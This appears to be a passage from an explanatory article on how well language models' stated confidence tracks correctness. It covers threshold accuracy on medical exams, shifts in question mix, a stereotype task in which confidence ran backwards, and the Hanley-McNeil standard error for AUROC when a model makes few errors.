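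On the English exam questions, Jev gave 132 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 98.5% of them were right (95% interval 94.6% to 99.6%). On the cases, it gave 13 answers a probability that high, and 84.6% were right (57.8% to 95.7%). Under the same scoring, answering only at or above 0.90 would gain 112 points on the exam and lose 7 on the cases. The loss comes from two errors in 13 answers, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Jev was also overconfident across all the cases, with an average probability of 0.66 and an accuracy of 50%. Its probabilities also ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably on the cases (AUROC 0.74) than on the English exam (0.92).

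GPT-6 Sol, which wrote its probabilities in its reply, did better on both sets. It stated at least 0.90 for 170 exam answers in each language and for 23 of the cases, and all of those answers were correct. But the confidence interval for the 23 cases has a lower bound of 85.7%, below the 90% that the scoring requires.

Madrid-García and colleagues also included 18 cases in which none of the candidate diagnoses was correct. The models had to choose one anyway, and six of the nine model configurations gave at least one of these choices a probability of 0.90 or more. A graded sample in which the right answer is always among the options would not reveal this kind of error.

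The mix of questions can also shift within a single task. In EarthRecord, some answers follow from a formula applied to the data, while others require the agent to map changes from the images. Gemini's average confidence was 0.94 on the first kind and 0.91 on the second, but its accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. If a developer set Gemini's confidence threshold using mostly formula questions, the system would release far too many wrong answers once mapping questions became common.

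The data can also change while the questions stay the same. Zhang and colleagues altered one satellite's readings, in most cases by up to 20%, to imitate a faulty instrument. Of the answers that models had got right in all three attempts, 53.5% became wrong. The old threshold would catch these errors only if confidence also fell, and they do not report whether it did.

### A task on which confidence ran backwards

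No confidence threshold can help if higher confidence goes with worse answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the models had to match each answer to its writer and state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and the 45-year-old's was casual and about hockey tickets, so a model that relied on age stereotypes would match them incorrectly.

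The accuracies below come from the version of the task with no added context. Mean confidence and its correlation with correctness pool four versions of the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67.7 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88.0 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 62.4 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 88.3 | −0.14 |
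| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73.3 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 84.6 | −0.27 |

The correlations for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6 Sol are indistinguishable from zero. For the three models with negative correlations, a reviewer who was sent the low-confidence answers would tend to get the better ones. If confidence were normally distributed with equal spread among right and wrong answers, GPT-4o's correlation would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.33 and Fable's to about 0.60.

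In an extreme case from the table, a system that chose between models by their confidence would pick DeepSeek V4, which was right 23% of the time, over Fable 5, which was right 94% of the time.

These results come from only three texts, which Lee presented to the models in 1,075 usable sessions. If a model is always surest about the same text and always assigns it to the wrong writer, that alone can make the correlation negative, and repeating the question adds no independent evidence. The matches within a session also depend on each other, since getting two right forces the third to be right, but Lee's significance tests for the correlations treat every match as independent and so overstate the certainty. Lee presents the work as a case study, not an estimate of how often such failures occur. It does show that when a misleading cue makes a model sure of a wrong answer, its confidence can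 be higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Too few errors to measure ordering

Strong models create a different difficulty, because they may give too few wrong answers for a reliable AUROC. The Hanley-McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error of an AUROC of A from R right and W wrong answers:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

Here Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than one random wrong answer. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the chance that one random right answer has higher confidence than two random wrong ones.

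An AUROC of 0.80 measured on 95 right and 5 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.08. Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so the numerator of the variance is 0.16 + 94 × 0.0267 + 4 × 0.0711 = 2.95, and the standard error is the square root of 2.95/475. The 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.95, so the ordering could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

Even this may be too optimistic, because the expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the two confidence distributions. Swapping the roles of right and wrong answers in the formula gives 0.12 instead of 0.08.

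The test has too few wrong answers, and adding more right ones hardly helps. With 950 right answers and the same 5 wrong ones, the standard error is still 0.07. With 50 of each, it would be about 0.045, although the total is only 100 answers.

Jev made 149 errors on MedQA, so its AUROC of 0.901 is fairly precise. The formula gives a standard error of 0.0096, close to the 0.010 implied by the interval that Freyer and colleagues computed by resampling. For EarthRecord, it gives about 0.024 for both Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 5.5 if every run counts as independent, and about 0.04 if the three attempts at a question count as one. The 0.12 difference between these two models' AUROCs is therefore probably real, but the 0.03 difference between Opus and GPT-6 Sol could easily be due to chance.

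On the rheumatology exam, GPT-6 Luna made four errors in each language and GPT-6 Sol made one. Madrid-García and colleagues did not compute an AUROC from fewer than five errors, so these two models, the most accurate on the exam, have none. Clef made 12 errors in English, and its AUROC of 0.79 still has a wide interval, from 0.64 to 0.92.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports the extreme case. The test used invented descriptions of patients whose memory problems came from either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. It had 36 cases with a definite answer, each with three versions of the prompt, for a total of 108 trials. GPT-5.5 got all of them right, so its AUROC was undefined, as there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Its average confidence was 78.6%, which gave it an ECE of 0.21 despite perfect accuracy.

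GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92 on the same trials, and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano had 0.87. Nazzal compared five models and concludes that newer or stronger ones don't necessarily have more informative confidence. These two models made only six or seven errors each, and the difference between their AUROCs is smaller than its standard error of about 0.06, so the test can't establish which model orders its answers better. The errors also came from very few cases. In GPT-4.1-nano's main run, five of the seven were on three cases that mixed signs of both conditions.

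Harder questions would produce more errors, and Nazzal recommends adding cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses. But a model's AUROC on deliberately hard cases may be higher or lower than on routine ones, where its errors are rare. Nazzal's design also allows confidence to be compared with the strength of the evidence, which is known in advance for each case, even when a model makes no errors. GPT-5.5 never gave a wrong answer, but its confidence still varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence.
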